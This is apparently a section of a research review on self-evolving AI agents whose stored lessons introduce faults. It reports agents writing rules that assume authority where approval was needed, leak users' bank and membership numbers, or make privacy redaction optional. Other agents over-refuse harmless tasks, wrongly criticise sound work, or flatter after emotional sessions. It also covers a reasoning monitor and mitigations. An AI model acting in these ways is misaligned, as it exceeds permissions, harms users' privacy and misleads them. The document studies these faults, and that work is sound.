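An agent's stored lessons may be worth having even if they cause some faults. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the faults in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After each early task, the agent reflected on the feedback and could then change its standing instructions, memory procedures or skills. The researchers then switched off further changes and tested the agent on later tasks. They gave the same tests to a paired agent that had never changed.

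The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents failed none. The safety comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, and the zero is largely a result of how Das and colleagues selected the tests. They began with tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then reworded them, looking for versions that the evolved agent failed and the unchanged one still passed.

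A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). The search targeted the evolved agents' failures here too, so even this eight-point gap may be too large. The experiment is good evidence that stored lessons can cause new faults, but it can't show how common those faults are in ordinary use.

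A lesson drawn from helpful work can cause harm when an agent applies it later. After helping with insurance forms, one agent wrote a permanent rule to include full membership numbers in all such work. It later included those numbers and the user's bank account number in a message to a friend about dinner. The user's request had asked for these details, which makes the example weaker evidence of harm. Another agent's rule turned "approval needed" into an instruction to assume that the usual authority applied.

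Skills failed the selected tests most often, at 56%, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory procedures. One skill changed hiding private details from the default to an option that the agent had to request. Shao and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent built a program to remove personal details from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

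To prevent harmful replies, Das and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks Kimi K2.5's reasoning before each reply is sent. It would have stopped 56 of 79 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

### Stored feedback that reduced a fault

Memory can make an agent more cautious if it includes past refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into an agent's harmless work and controlled what it stored about them. When GPT-4o stored only its successful completions of harmful tasks, it complied with such tasks more and more often. When it stored refusals, alone or together with completions, the increase was much smaller. But it also succeeded less often on harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. The researchers chose which records to keep, whereas a deployed agent would have to judge for itself which of its refusals were right.

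Liang and colleagues found the same overshoot with feedback about flattery. In some sessions, users were frustrated that people had praised or reassured them instead of correcting them, which had led to a setback such as a failed exam. The agents stored notes about this, often as a standing rule for judging the user's work. Afterwards, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Fable 5 did so in 54%, up from at most 4%.

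Requests for kindness had the opposite effect and made models more flattering. After users had shared painful news and asked for empathy, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a stronger one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. Users may therefore get unfair criticism in their next session after complaining about flattery, or flattery after asking for comfort.

### Inspecting and deleting lessons

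Developers can read, edit or delete stored lessons, unlike faults in a model's weights. Judging by the runs without memory, deleting all the lessons would return Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to unsafe rates below 1% in Liang and colleagues' high-stakes tasks. But it would also remove the useful lessons, which accounted for the rise in completed tasks in Das and colleagues' tests.

Deleting only the harmful lessons is harder, because they may look harmless. Liang and colleagues audited 599 notes, and a judge rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction, but the broadest notes did not consistently cause the most unsafe actions. Das and colleagues could trace failures to the agent's changes as a whole, but not with certainty to a single entry. That would require comparing two agents that differ only in that entry. A developer could make this comparison by removing one suspect lesson and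 repeating the task.

Developers can also weaken the influence of every lesson at once. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, unsafe choices in the shortcut cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%.

Other proposals focus on what an agent may store. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) favours lessons that apply only under narrow conditions and prohibits any that teach an agent to get around a safety mechanism. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes agents that test safety lessons before storing them and revise them after repeated failures. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, and having each change evaluated by something other than the agent that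 proposed it. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of changes and a tested way to return to an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version protects only future tasks, since it can't recall a payment or undo physical harm a robot has already caused.
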